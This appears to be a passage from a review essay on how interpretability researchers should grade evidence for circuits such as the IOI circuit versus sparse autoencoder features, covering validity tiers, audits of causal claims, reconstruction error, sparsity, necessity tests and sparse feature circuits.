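
$$\text{highest possible tier} = \min_{v}\ \text{ceiling}(v),$$

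where $v$ ranges over the five types of validity and each type sets a ceiling according to how well the claim does on it. Excellent causal experiments therefore can't make up for an unreliable measurement, which is enough to keep a claim at Proposed.

### The verdicts on IOI and on features

The IOI circuit is rated "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported". Features as a class are rated "Proposed to Causally suggestive", and most features in any dictionary are at the lower end. The table compares the circuit and features on six criteria. "Specificity" here means that removing the part leaves other behaviours intact, not that a feature fires only on what its label describes.

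| Criterion | IOI circuit | SAE features as a class |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Pass, for the ablation used | Sometimes, for strong features |
| Sufficiency | Pass, for the ablation used | Sometimes, through steering |
| Specificity | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reliability | Not reported | Weak |
| Convergence of methods | Partial | Weak |
| Exclusion of alternatives | Weak | Not done |

IOI is ahead of features on most of these criteria, but on at least six of the 27, *Case Study* finds no test or report for either. These include whether an intervention has side effects and whether the result holds in other architectures. Features are ahead on one criterion, how far researchers can use the part to change the model's behaviour. The *Case Study* of IOI says that nobody has tried to steer that circuit. This is too harsh, because Wang and colleagues made the model favour the wrong name by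 reversing the signals from the S-Inhibition Heads.

Reliability means something different in each column. The IOI circuit lacks a confidence interval on its 87% faithfulness score. For features, the problem is that a second SAE, trained from a different random seed, finds a partly different dictionary. Circuits may have the same problem, since a second search might not find the same components. The circuits that Rai and colleagues found on two halves of the same data overlapped only partly, and Méloux and colleagues found rival IOI circuits that contain different heads.

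The comparison also sets the most thoroughly studied circuit in a language model against a typical feature. It would be fairer to compare the best of each or a typical example of each. According to the *Case Study* of SAE features, the strongest features approach Causally suggestive, the tier where *Verdicts* places most published circuits, so a good feature is less than one tier below an ordinary circuit.

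### Applying the rules to the verdicts

The weakest-link rule could put IOI lower than its verdict does. *Case Study* lists both the reliability and the calibration of the 87% as not reported. If unreliable measurement keeps a claim at Proposed, a strict reader would put IOI there too, alongside most features. A more lenient reader could leave IOI at Causally suggestive, because the conditions first mention reliability at the Mechanistically supported tier and nobody has shown that the 87% is unreliable. The low agreement between retrained SAEs would still hold most features back. But then a claim is safer if nobody measures its reliability, and the people who retrained SAEs lowered the standing of features by publishing the result.

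Neither reading supports the word "approaching", since the rules allow no position between tiers. IOI also lacks specificity, reliability and calibration, which the next tier requires. One could argue for Underdetermined instead, because Méloux and colleagues found rival circuits, but that depends on whether those circuits use a different algorithm or carry out the same one with different heads.

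The tiers are not settled. In Mechanistic Validity, the overview of validity types ranks Triangulated below Mechanistically supported, while the list of tiers ranks it above. According to the overview, no published paper has reached Validated, but the list gives that status to two results from toy models, one of which is an account of how a one-layer transformer does modular addition. Both sources agree on the order of the two lowest tiers, so the comparison between IOI and features still holds, but they differ on what would move IOI up a tier.

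Some entries for IOI also conflict with the original experiments. *Case Study* gives 87% both as the performance that remains when the circuit runs alone and as the performance the model loses without the circuit. Wang and colleagues reported 87% only for the first. As evidence of necessity, *Case Study* says that removing one Name Mover lowers the logit difference by about 1.2, a third of the total. Yet it fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers. The larger figure may come from path patching, which can block a head's direct route to the output without giving the Backup Name Movers a chance to respond. *Case Study* also understates some of the evidence. It says that the link from the Duplicate Token Heads to the S-Inhibition Heads is inferred from the order of the layers, although Wang and colleagues tested it by swapping in outputs from other sentences.

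Published work had already filled several of the blanks for features:

- *Case Study* says that researchers judge features only on their strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues had both checked weak activations too.
- It says that only clamping at unnaturally high values has shown an effect on behaviour. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature, they had already shown an effect at ordinary strengths.
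- It describes the links between features as unmapped. Samuel Marks and colleagues had published *Sparse Feature Circuits*, about causal graphs built from features, in 2024.
- It says that nobody has checked whether features stay the same when the conditions change. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary and found that about a third of a larger SAE's features were missing from a smaller one.

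The last of these results counts against features, so filling in the missing evidence does not always strengthen the case for them. The favourable results mostly concern a few features that researchers chose to study. For most of the other thousands or millions in a dictionary, nobody has published an ablation, a test of side effects or a comparison with rival labels, so "not tested" is a fair description. The framework is therefore more useful for identifying missing evidence than for ranking the two kinds of claim. Both lack much of the same evidence, and their difference in tier depends partly on uneven rules and an uneven comparison.

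### What causal papers disclose

A less demanding version of the single standard would require researchers to state their assumptions, but would not require every claim to pass every test. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that any interpretability paper that makes a causal claim should disclose its identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which the evidence distinguishes the claimed cause from its rivals. They separate these assumptions from validation scores, such as faithfulness or the effect of steering, which measure what happened in an experiment.

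Patching a set of heads may restore the correct answer, but this shows that the heads carry the task only if the patch has not activated a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. Similarly, steering a feature may change the output as expected. This shows that the direction has an effect, but not that the SAE has found the model's own units rather than one of many ways to divide up the same activations. Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching and four for SAEs. Although the assumptions differ, researchers should state them whichever method they use.

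Under this proposal, researchers would state in the abstract whether their claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. They would list their assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they would report a test, show how the conclusions change if the assumption fails, or say what finding would count against it. Researchers who don't want to do this can avoid causal language and describe their results as associations.

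Lin and Liu audited ten papers from 2023 and 2024 to show that current work falls short. One coder searched the main text of each paper and found no section on identification assumptions in any of them, although six discussed some assumptions informally. The coder judged that the two circuit-discovery papers and the three SAE papers all used a validation score in place of the missing assumptions, so circuits did no better than features on this measure. Of the other five papers, three were coded "partial" and two "no", and those two were mainly about how validation can go wrong. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and do not claim that the counts represent the field.

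Two coders worked independently on a second audit of 30 papers. The table shows their agreement on the four questions. Cohen's $\kappa$ and Krippendorff's $\alpha$ both correct for chance agreement, so 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Question | Raw agreement | $\kappa$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
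| Does the paper disclose assumptions? | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Does it include a test that could refute the claim? | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Does a validation score replace the assumptions? | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Neither coder found a dedicated section in any of the 30 papers. Nineteen papers used a validation score in place of the assumptions if Lin and Liu resolved disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 did if they resolved them the other way. The 19 included all six SAE papers and two of the seven on activation patching, where earlier work on misleading patching results may have made researchers more careful.

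However, the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. An abstract can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so the finding of 0 out of 30 is very weak evidence that papers lack one. Lin and Liu nevertheless treat it as their most robust result. When another coder went through the same 30 records, agreement with the earlier codes on disclosure was close to chance ($\kappa = 0.08$). Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case, because it shows that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. Unclear coding rules or too little information in the abstracts could equally explain it.

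Lin and Liu also make errors about two of the central papers in their audit. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads, although the circuit has 26, and they place the features of Bricken and colleagues in GPT-2, although these came from a one-layer transformer. These errors don't affect the codes, but some of the codes are questionable too. Lin and Liu find no test in the IOI paper that could refute its claim, but the completeness test could have done so, and the circuit failed its hardest version. They also say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the problem of parallel pathways, although Wang and colleagues warned that backup heads complicate the search for a full mechanism. Lin and Liu likewise find no statement of assumptions by Bricken and colleagues, who had discussed the possibility that an SAE picks up patterns in the text that the network doesn't use.

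So the audit supports only the narrow claim that none of ten prominent papers collected its assumptions in one place. That would still be worth changing, because a reader of the IOI paper has to piece together from separate experiments which assumptions hold and which fail, and most feature papers give readers less information for doing this.

### Can a single feature be an explanation?

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what counts as an explanation, and some of their criteria would be harder for a feature to meet than any test so far. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw on this work to propose four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. It must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network itself and not the software around it. It must be ontic, meaning the things it mentions really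 exist in the network. It must be falsifiable. And it must be causal-mechanistic, meaning it follows a chain from cause to effect without unexplained gaps.

They illustrate the causal-mechanistic condition with a heavy cube. Saying that the cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms refers to real things but leaves out how those atoms make it heavy. Similarly, the Golden Gate Bridge feature might be a real variable in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, but the feature claim doesn't explain how the earlier layers recognise the bridge or how the later layers turn the feature into words. A single feature therefore can't meet this condition, however good the evidence for the feature. It might also fail the ontic condition, if the direction belongs to the dictionary and not to the model.

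A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), grades whole methods. On the causal-mechanistic condition, it gives SAEs the middle mark, which is for methods that explain part of a network and can contribute to a full explanation. It gives circuits the top mark, but for what circuit analysis aims to produce. The IOI circuit, the best-known example, still has several unexplained steps, so it also falls short of the top mark if the requirement "without gaps" is taken literally.

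Ayonrinde and Jaburi then list virtues that make one valid explanation better than another. One of the most important is that an explanation should be hard to vary. They call an explanation $E$ hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

$$hv(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ measures its complexity. In other words, no small change improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity. SAE features can do badly here. Some have almost no effect on the model's output, so a researcher can alter them freely without making the account of its behaviour any worse. Researchers can also enlarge the dictionary when the reconstruction is poor. This gives a separate reason to demand causal evidence for features, since a feature that demonstrably affects the output is no longer free to vary.

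A single standard need not always rank circuits above features, because features do better on other virtues. An SAE has to describe every activation at its layer with the same dictionary, whereas researchers usually find a new circuit for each task and pay little attention to how circuits fit together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore criticise circuit explanations for having too little in common with one another.

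Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want more from both features and circuits than matching outputs. The explanation must match the model's own steps at each layer, which they call explanatory faithfulness and others call mechanistic faithfulness. They argue that an explanation that predicts those steps accurately and survives interventions would be far from the truth only by a remarkable coincidence. So they think a circuit that passes the tests of Shi and colleagues probably describes the real mechanism. The argument is weaker when two rival explanations both succeed. They cite a case in which two research groups studied the same small model, trained on an algebraic task, and reached contradictory accounts that each appeared valid. Ruling out alternatives, the criterion on which features do so badly, therefore matters just as much for circuits.

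Even if a single feature can't be a full explanation, it might qualify as part of one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and an intervention on the pattern must be able to make the model treat one input as another. Some features come close to meeting all three. The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, carries information about errors and can make the model treat a correct program as faulty, though perhaps only at unnatural strengths. But to show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to remove it and measure the harm to performance on a particular task, and researchers usually don't specify a task when they make claims about a feature.

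## The case for fitting the standard to the object and the claim

Under a single standard, the lack of a stated task counts against a claim about a feature. One could also conclude that researchers designed the circuit tests for a different kind of object, and that a uniform checklist penalizes features for not being circuits. People who take this view still want evidence, but of a kind that fits what a feature is and what the researcher claims about it.

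### How a dictionary differs from a circuit

A circuit is defined by the task it performs, but a feature for Arabic script might help the model continue a news article, copy a quotation or guess the language of the next paragraph. If removing the feature has no effect on one of these tasks, the model may still use it for the others. An effect on all three wouldn't count against the feature either, whereas if a circuit affected many unrelated tasks, naming it after one of them would describe it badly.

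The parts of most circuits exist before the analysis. An attention head is in the architecture whatever anyone thinks it does, but a dictionary of features comes from training a second network. We can therefore ask whether a feature's direction is a unit of the model at all, a question that doesn't arise for heads. This is a reason to require more evidence for features. The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because researchers still decide that the circuit consists of those 26 heads, and Miller and colleagues showed that which components are included can depend on the method of ablation.

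A circuit paper usually makes one main claim, while a dictionary comes with thousands or millions. Nobody can repeat the IOI experiments for 34 million features, and with so many candidates some will fit a label by chance. Researchers need different tests for claims about the whole dictionary and claims about a single feature. A random sample, like the one Bricken and colleagues scored blind, can support the claim that most features in a dictionary are interpretable, but it can't show that a particular feature detects deception.

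### What the circuit tests become

Most of the circuit tests have a counterpart that researchers already report for SAEs, but the counterpart often answers a different question.

| Circuit test | Version for a dictionary | How the question changes |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Loss kept when the reconstruction replaces the activation | From one task to text in general |
| Completeness | Reconstruction error | From missing parts the task needs to missing variance of any kind |
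| Minimality | Few active features, or features that can't be split | From whether a part is needed to how many there are, or how fine |
| Necessity and sufficiency | Effect of removing or adding one feature | Hardly at all, once there is a task |

For faithfulness, let $L(x)$ be the model's usual cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Let $L(\hat{x})$ be the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L(\varnothing)$ the loss when the activation is ablated. The share of the loss recovered is

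$$\frac{L(\varnothing) - L(\hat{x})}{L(\varnothing) - L(x)}.$$

This score has the same form as the one Rai and colleagues used for circuits, and the same weakness, since it depends on which ablation is used. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.3. If ablation raises the loss to 9.0, the score is 95%. If a gentler ablation raises it only to 5.0, the same reconstruction scores 85%.

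The score also measures the dictionary as a whole, so a reconstruction may preserve nearly all of the model's predictions even if one feature has the wrong label or no effect. And since the rest of the model runs as usual, a high score means that the later layers can use the reconstruction, but it doesn't identify the steps by which they do so, as a circuit is supposed to.

### Reconstruction error as a completeness gap

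For a dictionary, the usual substitute for the completeness test involves no removal of parts and no task. It is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0.2 means that the SAE misses 20% of the variation in the activations. It counts large variations more heavily than small ones, regardless of how much the model uses them.

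The share of variance explained can be badly misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance. Almost all of that variance lies along a single direction, which the SAEs reproduce nearly perfectly. If this direction accounts for a share $w_1$ of the total variance, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the unexplained fraction of the total. For Qwen the factor is roughly 890, so the SAEs leave 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Across the models in the study, SAEs with 64 active features left between 12% and 33% of it unexplained.

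Even a corrected figure wouldn't show which tasks performance drops on. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions with equal error and sparsity can preserve different information. For example, one SAE might reconstruct the activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ as $(0.8,0)$ and $(0,1)$, while another reconstructs them as $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.8)$. Both have a total squared error of 0.04 and use one feature per activation. But a later component that reads only the first coordinate gets the right values from the second SAE and a wrong one from the first.

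Experiments support the same conclusion. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that explain less variance than ordinary ones in Pythia-1.4B but recover more of the loss when reconstructions replace the activations at several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B and tests how well the effects of individual features account for their combined effect. Reconstruction error was a very poor predictor of one measure of failure, with correlations of −0.08 for copying, −0.11 for subject–verb agreement and −0.01 for IOI. A useful predictor would have a clearly positive correlation.

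The missing part isn't random noise, however. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined 329 SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They split each error into a part that a linear map can predict from the original activation and a remainder:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r.$$

The predictable part, $Bx$, explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even easier to predict. A linear function of the activation explained 80% to 95% of its variance in most layers, though much less in the earliest and last ones. Engels and colleagues take this to mean that the SAEs are mostly failing to learn some large subspaces of the activations. Bigger dictionaries also tended to do poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

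Bigger dictionaries reduced $Bx$. But in the middle layers, with sparsity held fixed, the remainder $r$ stayed at about the same share of the activation's variance across a wide range of dictionary sizes. In other layers it fell a little. If the pattern in the middle layers continues, adding features alone will not eliminate the error. Searching for a better combination of the existing features cut the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left $r$ almost unchanged.

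Engels and colleagues suspect that $r$ contains few undiscovered ordinary features. To test this, they trained one new SAE on $r$ and another on $Bx$. The SAE for $r$ left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for $Bx$, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are small and come from one pair of SAEs, so they make the suspicion plausible but don't confirm it.

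The remainder affects the model's predictions, which improved when either part of the error was added back to the reconstruction, roughly in proportion to the part's size. Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute over whether these errors are unusually harmful. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that they damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later work found no such gap when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations, so the errors may be no worse than other realistic changes.

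How much a dictionary misses also depends on the text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis with SAEs for clinical text in Gemma-2-9b. These had smaller errors than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and less of the error was linearly predictable, which is consistent with the specialised dictionaries having learned features the general ones lacked. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) finds that reconstruction error is often larger on inputs unlike the training data. Any figure for a dictionary's completeness should therefore come with a description of the text used to measure it, just as a figure for a circuit's completeness should come with a description of the prompts.

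A large error doesn't refute the features that the SAE found. The Arabic feature could be real even if the dictionary had no feature for Hebrew. The error matters much more for claims about absence. An auditor who searches a dictionary for signs of deception and finds none has learned little if a third of the relevant variation is missing. The error also matters to anyone who claims that a few features together explain a behaviour, which is why some researchers who build circuits out of features include the error as a separate node in the graph.

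### Sparsity in place of minimality

For a dictionary, researchers usually report sparsity, the average number of features active on a token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{number of } i \text{ with } f_i(x) > 0\big].$$

A low $L_0$ makes an activation easier to read, but it doesn't show that the model's computation depends on any of the active features. Describing an activation with ten useless features gives a lower $L_0$ than describing it with fifty useful ones.

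A lower $L_0$ is not always more accurate, either. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that the wrong $L_0$ produces incorrect features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on synthetic data with 128 known features, in which one type of SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but 23.4% when it could use 50. In a real model, nobody knows the right number. The right level of sparsity may also vary by feature, since a model could need some properties on nearly every token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defends features that are active more than 10% of the time, which a strict sparsity rule would treat as defects.

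An SAE can do fairly well on both reconstruction and sparsity and still recover almost none of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on synthetic activations with 3,200 true features. Three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered hardly any of the features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When the features varied in frequency, TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the designs mostly found the most common features. Synthetic data may be unlike a language model's activations, but it lets researchers check an SAE's features against the true ones.

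Minimality could instead mean that a feature can't be split into smaller ones. Larger dictionaries often split features, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that removing one fragment may then understate how much the model relies on the concept, because other fragments still carry it. They also discuss absorption, in which a specialised feature activates in place of a general one, so the general feature stays inactive even though the information is present. Circuit researchers who work with whole heads have no equivalent problem, because they can test whether a head is needed without asking whether it is the right size.

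### Necessity and sufficiency need a task

These two tests carry over with the least change. Let $m_T(x)$ be the model's score on task $T$ when the activation is $x$. The necessity of feature $i$ is the average drop in the score when its contribution disappears:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,m_T(x) - m_T\big(x - f_i(x)\,d_i\big)\,\big].$$

For sufficiency, the researcher adds the direction to an activation $x'$ from an input that lacks the property, at a strength $a$ that the feature reaches naturally:

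$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\,m_T(x' + a\,d_i) - m_T(x')\,\big].$$

Both edits leave the reconstruction error in place.

The choice of $T$ can determine whether a feature looks important. If removing the Arabic feature raised the loss by 1 on Arabic script, which is 0.13% of the training tokens, and changed nothing else, the average loss over all text would rise by only 0.0013. The feature would look dispensable on general text but important on Arabic script.

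Once a researcher has chosen a task, testing a feature raises the same difficulties as testing a circuit. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model may use a feature but still be able to do the task without it, because something else carries the same information. The Backup Name Movers play this role in the IOI circuit. Adding a feature may also produce the behaviour on some inputs but not others. Neither difficulty justifies exempting features from the standard. A researcher who claims that a model uses a feature can pick a task on which it should matter and run both tests.

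### Evidence graded by claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues propose matching the evidence to the claim. They separate four outcomes that a study of SAEs might achieve, none of which guarantees another. Recoverability means that the SAE finds a specified target structure. Semantic interpretability means that a feature's description yields predictions that could distinguish that description from its rivals. Mechanistic faithfulness means that an explanation identifies computation the original model uses. Behavioural utility means success on a practical task.

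Their grading scheme covers four types of claim, which don't exactly match the outcomes. It has no row for recoverability and two for practical use, one for prediction and one for control.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a feature | A label based on selected activating examples | The label predicts activation on new positive and negative examples | It survives difficult counterexamples and separates the feature from similar ones |
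| Prediction | A correlation in the training data | Good results on held-out data against a relevant baseline | Tests of generalisation, calibration, confounding and data leakage, with matched supervision |
| Mechanistic role | Features active together, or effects without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Changes of meaning in the input, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of alternative pathways |
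| Control of a task | A few chosen successes | Improvement over a baseline, with other capabilities checked | Matched baselines, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

The evidence that the Arabic feature fires on Arabic script is moderate, because the comparison with a statistical detector goes well beyond a few chosen examples. Stronger evidence would also require a label that distinguishes this feature from its neighbours, but "Arabic script" fits the other feature, which fires on the prefix "al-", just as well.

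Now suppose someone claims that turning up the same feature is a good way to make a model write in Arabic. The evidence for this is weak. Clamping the feature did produce Arabic script, but Bricken and colleagues were answering a different question and had no reason to compare clamping with other methods of control or to check what else it changed. The ablation result would count as moderate evidence for the claim that the model uses the feature to predict Arabic, so a single grade for the feature would hide the difference in evidence between the two claims.

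The scheme still leaves graders to judge how accurate a label's predictions must be and which controls are adequate, so two graders could disagree about the same study. Lamsiyah and colleagues deliberately avoid turning the tests into a checklist. They note that a failed test for side effects may weaken the claim that an edit is specific without casting doubt on its main effect. Avoiding a checklist is sensible for a single claim, but it makes features harder to compare across papers.

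### A ladder of causal claims

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests. An associational claim is that some activation pattern predicts refusal. An interventional claim is that changing the pattern changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual claim is that a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that got past its defences. Evidence for a lower claim doesn't establish a higher one.

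They place SAE training on the bottom rung because it produces a sparse description of the activations without intervening on the model. An automatically written label is there too, even when it predicts activations on new text. Circuit discovery is one rung up because it ablates parts of the model. Yet researchers often use all three to support claims on the top rung, such as that the features are the model's concepts or that a circuit is *the* circuit for a behaviour. By this measure, the typical circuit has better evidence than the typical feature, but claims about either can go beyond the evidence.

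Even on the right rung, more than one claim may fit the evidence. Joshi and colleagues argue that the purpose determines how far researchers have to narrow the possibilities. For steering, it may be enough to find the subspace that contains a concept, even if the individual directions in it are arbitrary. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual directions. A dictionary could therefore be good enough for steering but not for editing.

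Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how papers word their claims, using 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. A language model assigned a rung to each claim's method and a rung to its wording. It classed "predicts" as associational and "mediates" as interventional, and put "encodes" and "performs" on the top rung. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of claims, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. When they stopped counting mismatches that rested only on conventional verbs or on the word "the", the figure fell to 47%.

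Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of the five types, 0.64. The study gives no separate rate for SAE papers. The result is awkward for anyone who treats circuits as the model of good practice, although part of it comes from coding rules that automatically place a phrase like "the circuit" on the top rung. Joshi and colleagues didn't sample the papers systematically. Seven language models repeated the coding, with only moderate agreement on which rung the wording belonged to (Krippendorff's $\alpha = 0.56$), and the models may share the same biases. The study therefore measures how easily a reader could take a claim too strongly, not how many claims are false.

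### From representation to organisation

The ladder puts every successful intervention on the same rung, although interventions can support quite different conclusions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on the history of neuroscience to make finer distinctions. They want researchers to distinguish information that is present in a system from information the system uses, evidence that a part matters from knowledge of its function, and a list of the parts' functions from an account of how those functions fit together.

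Knowing that a part matters isn't enough to know what it does. Silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its song. Permanently destroying the region also disrupts the song, but the bird recovers. The sudden silencing apparently upsets downstream circuits, so its effect doesn't reveal the region's own role. Removing a feature could mislead researchers in the same way. To establish a feature's role, Hu and colleagues would have researchers state what operation it performs, then predict where an edit should have effects, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

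Their example of organisation is a motor area in mice, where both hemispheres hold activity that predicts a movement during the delay before it. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both, it didn't recover before the delay ended. So the two sides partly duplicate each other, and one can restore the other. Testing each side alone could not have shown this. For a feature, the corresponding question is which earlier features it depends on and which later ones depend on it. Most claims about single features don't address this question, and by this account they don't need to, as long as nobody presents the feature as a mechanism.

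Two of the principles are reasons not to judge features by their own standards. Hu and colleagues say that every conclusion depends on how researchers measured, and that the choice of object, whether neuron, feature or circuit, is itself a hypothesis. If so, an SAE researcher has to check whether whole subspaces or the original neurons explain the behaviour better, and can't just assume that features are the right units and ask only for tests that suit them. A last principle is to look for what stays the same across training runs and conditions, and to reconsider the choice of object if what stays the same is something else. Hu and colleagues therefore describe their principles as questions to return to, not as a static checklist.

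### Whether the standard is still uniform

A defender of the single standard could accept nearly all of this. If someone says that a model uses a certain part to do a certain task, Lamsiyah and colleagues would ask for a targeted intervention and a test of alternative pathways, whether the part is a head or a direction. Features seem to face a lower standard only when researchers claim less about them. For example, the claim that a feature fires on Arabic script is easier to support than the IOI claim because it doesn't involve what the model does next.

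This reply is right about claims of use, but the objects still differ, because the same sentence can carry different assumptions. "The model uses this head" assumes only that the head exists, which nobody doubts, while "the model uses this feature" also assumes that the dictionary has picked out something in the model. Holding both claims to the same bar therefore requires more evidence for the feature. Fitting the tests to the object makes the standard stricter for features in this respect, and more lenient only where a circuit test checks something that the feature claim doesn't assert.

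The other worry is that researchers will state a weak claim and let readers infer a stronger one. A paper could say that a feature is associated with deceptive text and call it "the deception feature" throughout, without testing whether the model uses it. Each sentence would meet the standard for the claim it makes. The pilot study suggests that this gap between stated and implied claims is common enough to matter, though it attributes the gap mostly to loose vocabulary.

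One remedy is to grade the claim that readers will probably take away, including from the title and the label. Joshi and colleagues did something similar when they coded "may encode" at the same level as "encodes". Grading this way would make evasion harder, but it would also treat a researcher who hedges honestly like one who doesn't hedge. A researcher can avoid this problem by using a plainer name, such as "a feature active on text about deception", until there is evidence that the model uses the feature.

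## The case for judging features by the circuits they form

A circuit could provide evidence that a model uses a feature. If researchers trace how a model gets from its input to its answer and find that a feature is one of the steps, the tests that support the circuit also support the feature. People who take this view see no need for a separate feature standard. They consider a feature only a candidate until someone has tested a mechanism that includes it. This view also returns to the older definition of a circuit, in which the nodes were features rather than attention heads.

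### Circuits built from features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits of this kind in Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers. They trained 19 SAEs on it, one for the token embeddings and three for each layer (attention output, MLP output and residual stream). Since every SAE misses part of the activation, they wrote each activation as an exact sum of features and an error:

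$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + \epsilon(x).$$

Each feature activation $f_i(x)$ is a node in their graph, and so is each error $\epsilon(x)$. A feature node is a single number, while an error node is a vector.

To choose the nodes that matter for a task, they used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the node takes the value it has on the other input:

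$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

This is activation patching applied to one feature. Patching every feature separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

If $m$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of a feature, and the feature is at 0 on the singular sentence and 3 on the plural one, the estimated effect is 1.5. This assumes that $m$ changes linearly with the feature. The estimate was too low in the earliest parts of the model, so the researchers instead used gradients at ten points between the two values. They kept the nodes whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold, then did the same for edges.

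The task was subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. In the hardest kinds, other words separate the subject from its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does", not "do". Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness with mean ablation. Fewer than 100 feature and error nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Marks and colleagues left the earliest layers out of this measurement because those layers respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different words.

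To test completeness, Marks and colleagues removed the circuit and ran the rest of the model. Removing a few nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with every error node still in place, whereas getting the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds. This test corresponds to the case of the IOI completeness test that removes the whole circuit. Marks and colleagues did not run a greedy search for harder cases or test minimality, so their circuits have passed less demanding tests than the 26 heads in the IOI circuit faced.

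### What the error nodes carry

These circuits are small partly because each error node counts as one node, even though it can hold everything the SAE missed at that location. Marks and colleagues concede that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair. The SAEs missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues give no overall figure for the share of the causal effect that the errors carry, but they did test removing the error nodes. Removing those in the residual stream severely reduced performance, and no circuit of any size could restore it. Removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

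Because error terms make up for whatever the features miss, even a dictionary of random directions would reproduce the model perfectly if the circuit included every node. High faithfulness is therefore weak evidence of a dictionary's quality unless the features account for most of the effect. Marks and colleagues noticed that the error nodes accounted for less of the effect in better SAEs, and they suggest using that share to measure an SAE's quality.

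Marks and colleagues also raised the threshold to get a circuit small enough to read. The resulting circuit for agreement across a relative clause had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause begins and ends, and later ones promote the matching verb form. This account is plausible, but it covers only about a fifth of the model's performance. The score is surprisingly low, since fewer than 100 nodes were supposed to explain most of the behaviour, and Marks and colleagues don't explain the difference.

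The features in the circuits were easier to interpret than others. On a scale from 0 to 100, raters gave random features an average of 52.8 and the features with the largest causal effect on subject-verb agreement 62.3. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and neurons chosen by their causal effect 30.2, so choosing neurons this way didn't help. The raters were machine learning researchers from a single online community, and other people might have given different scores.

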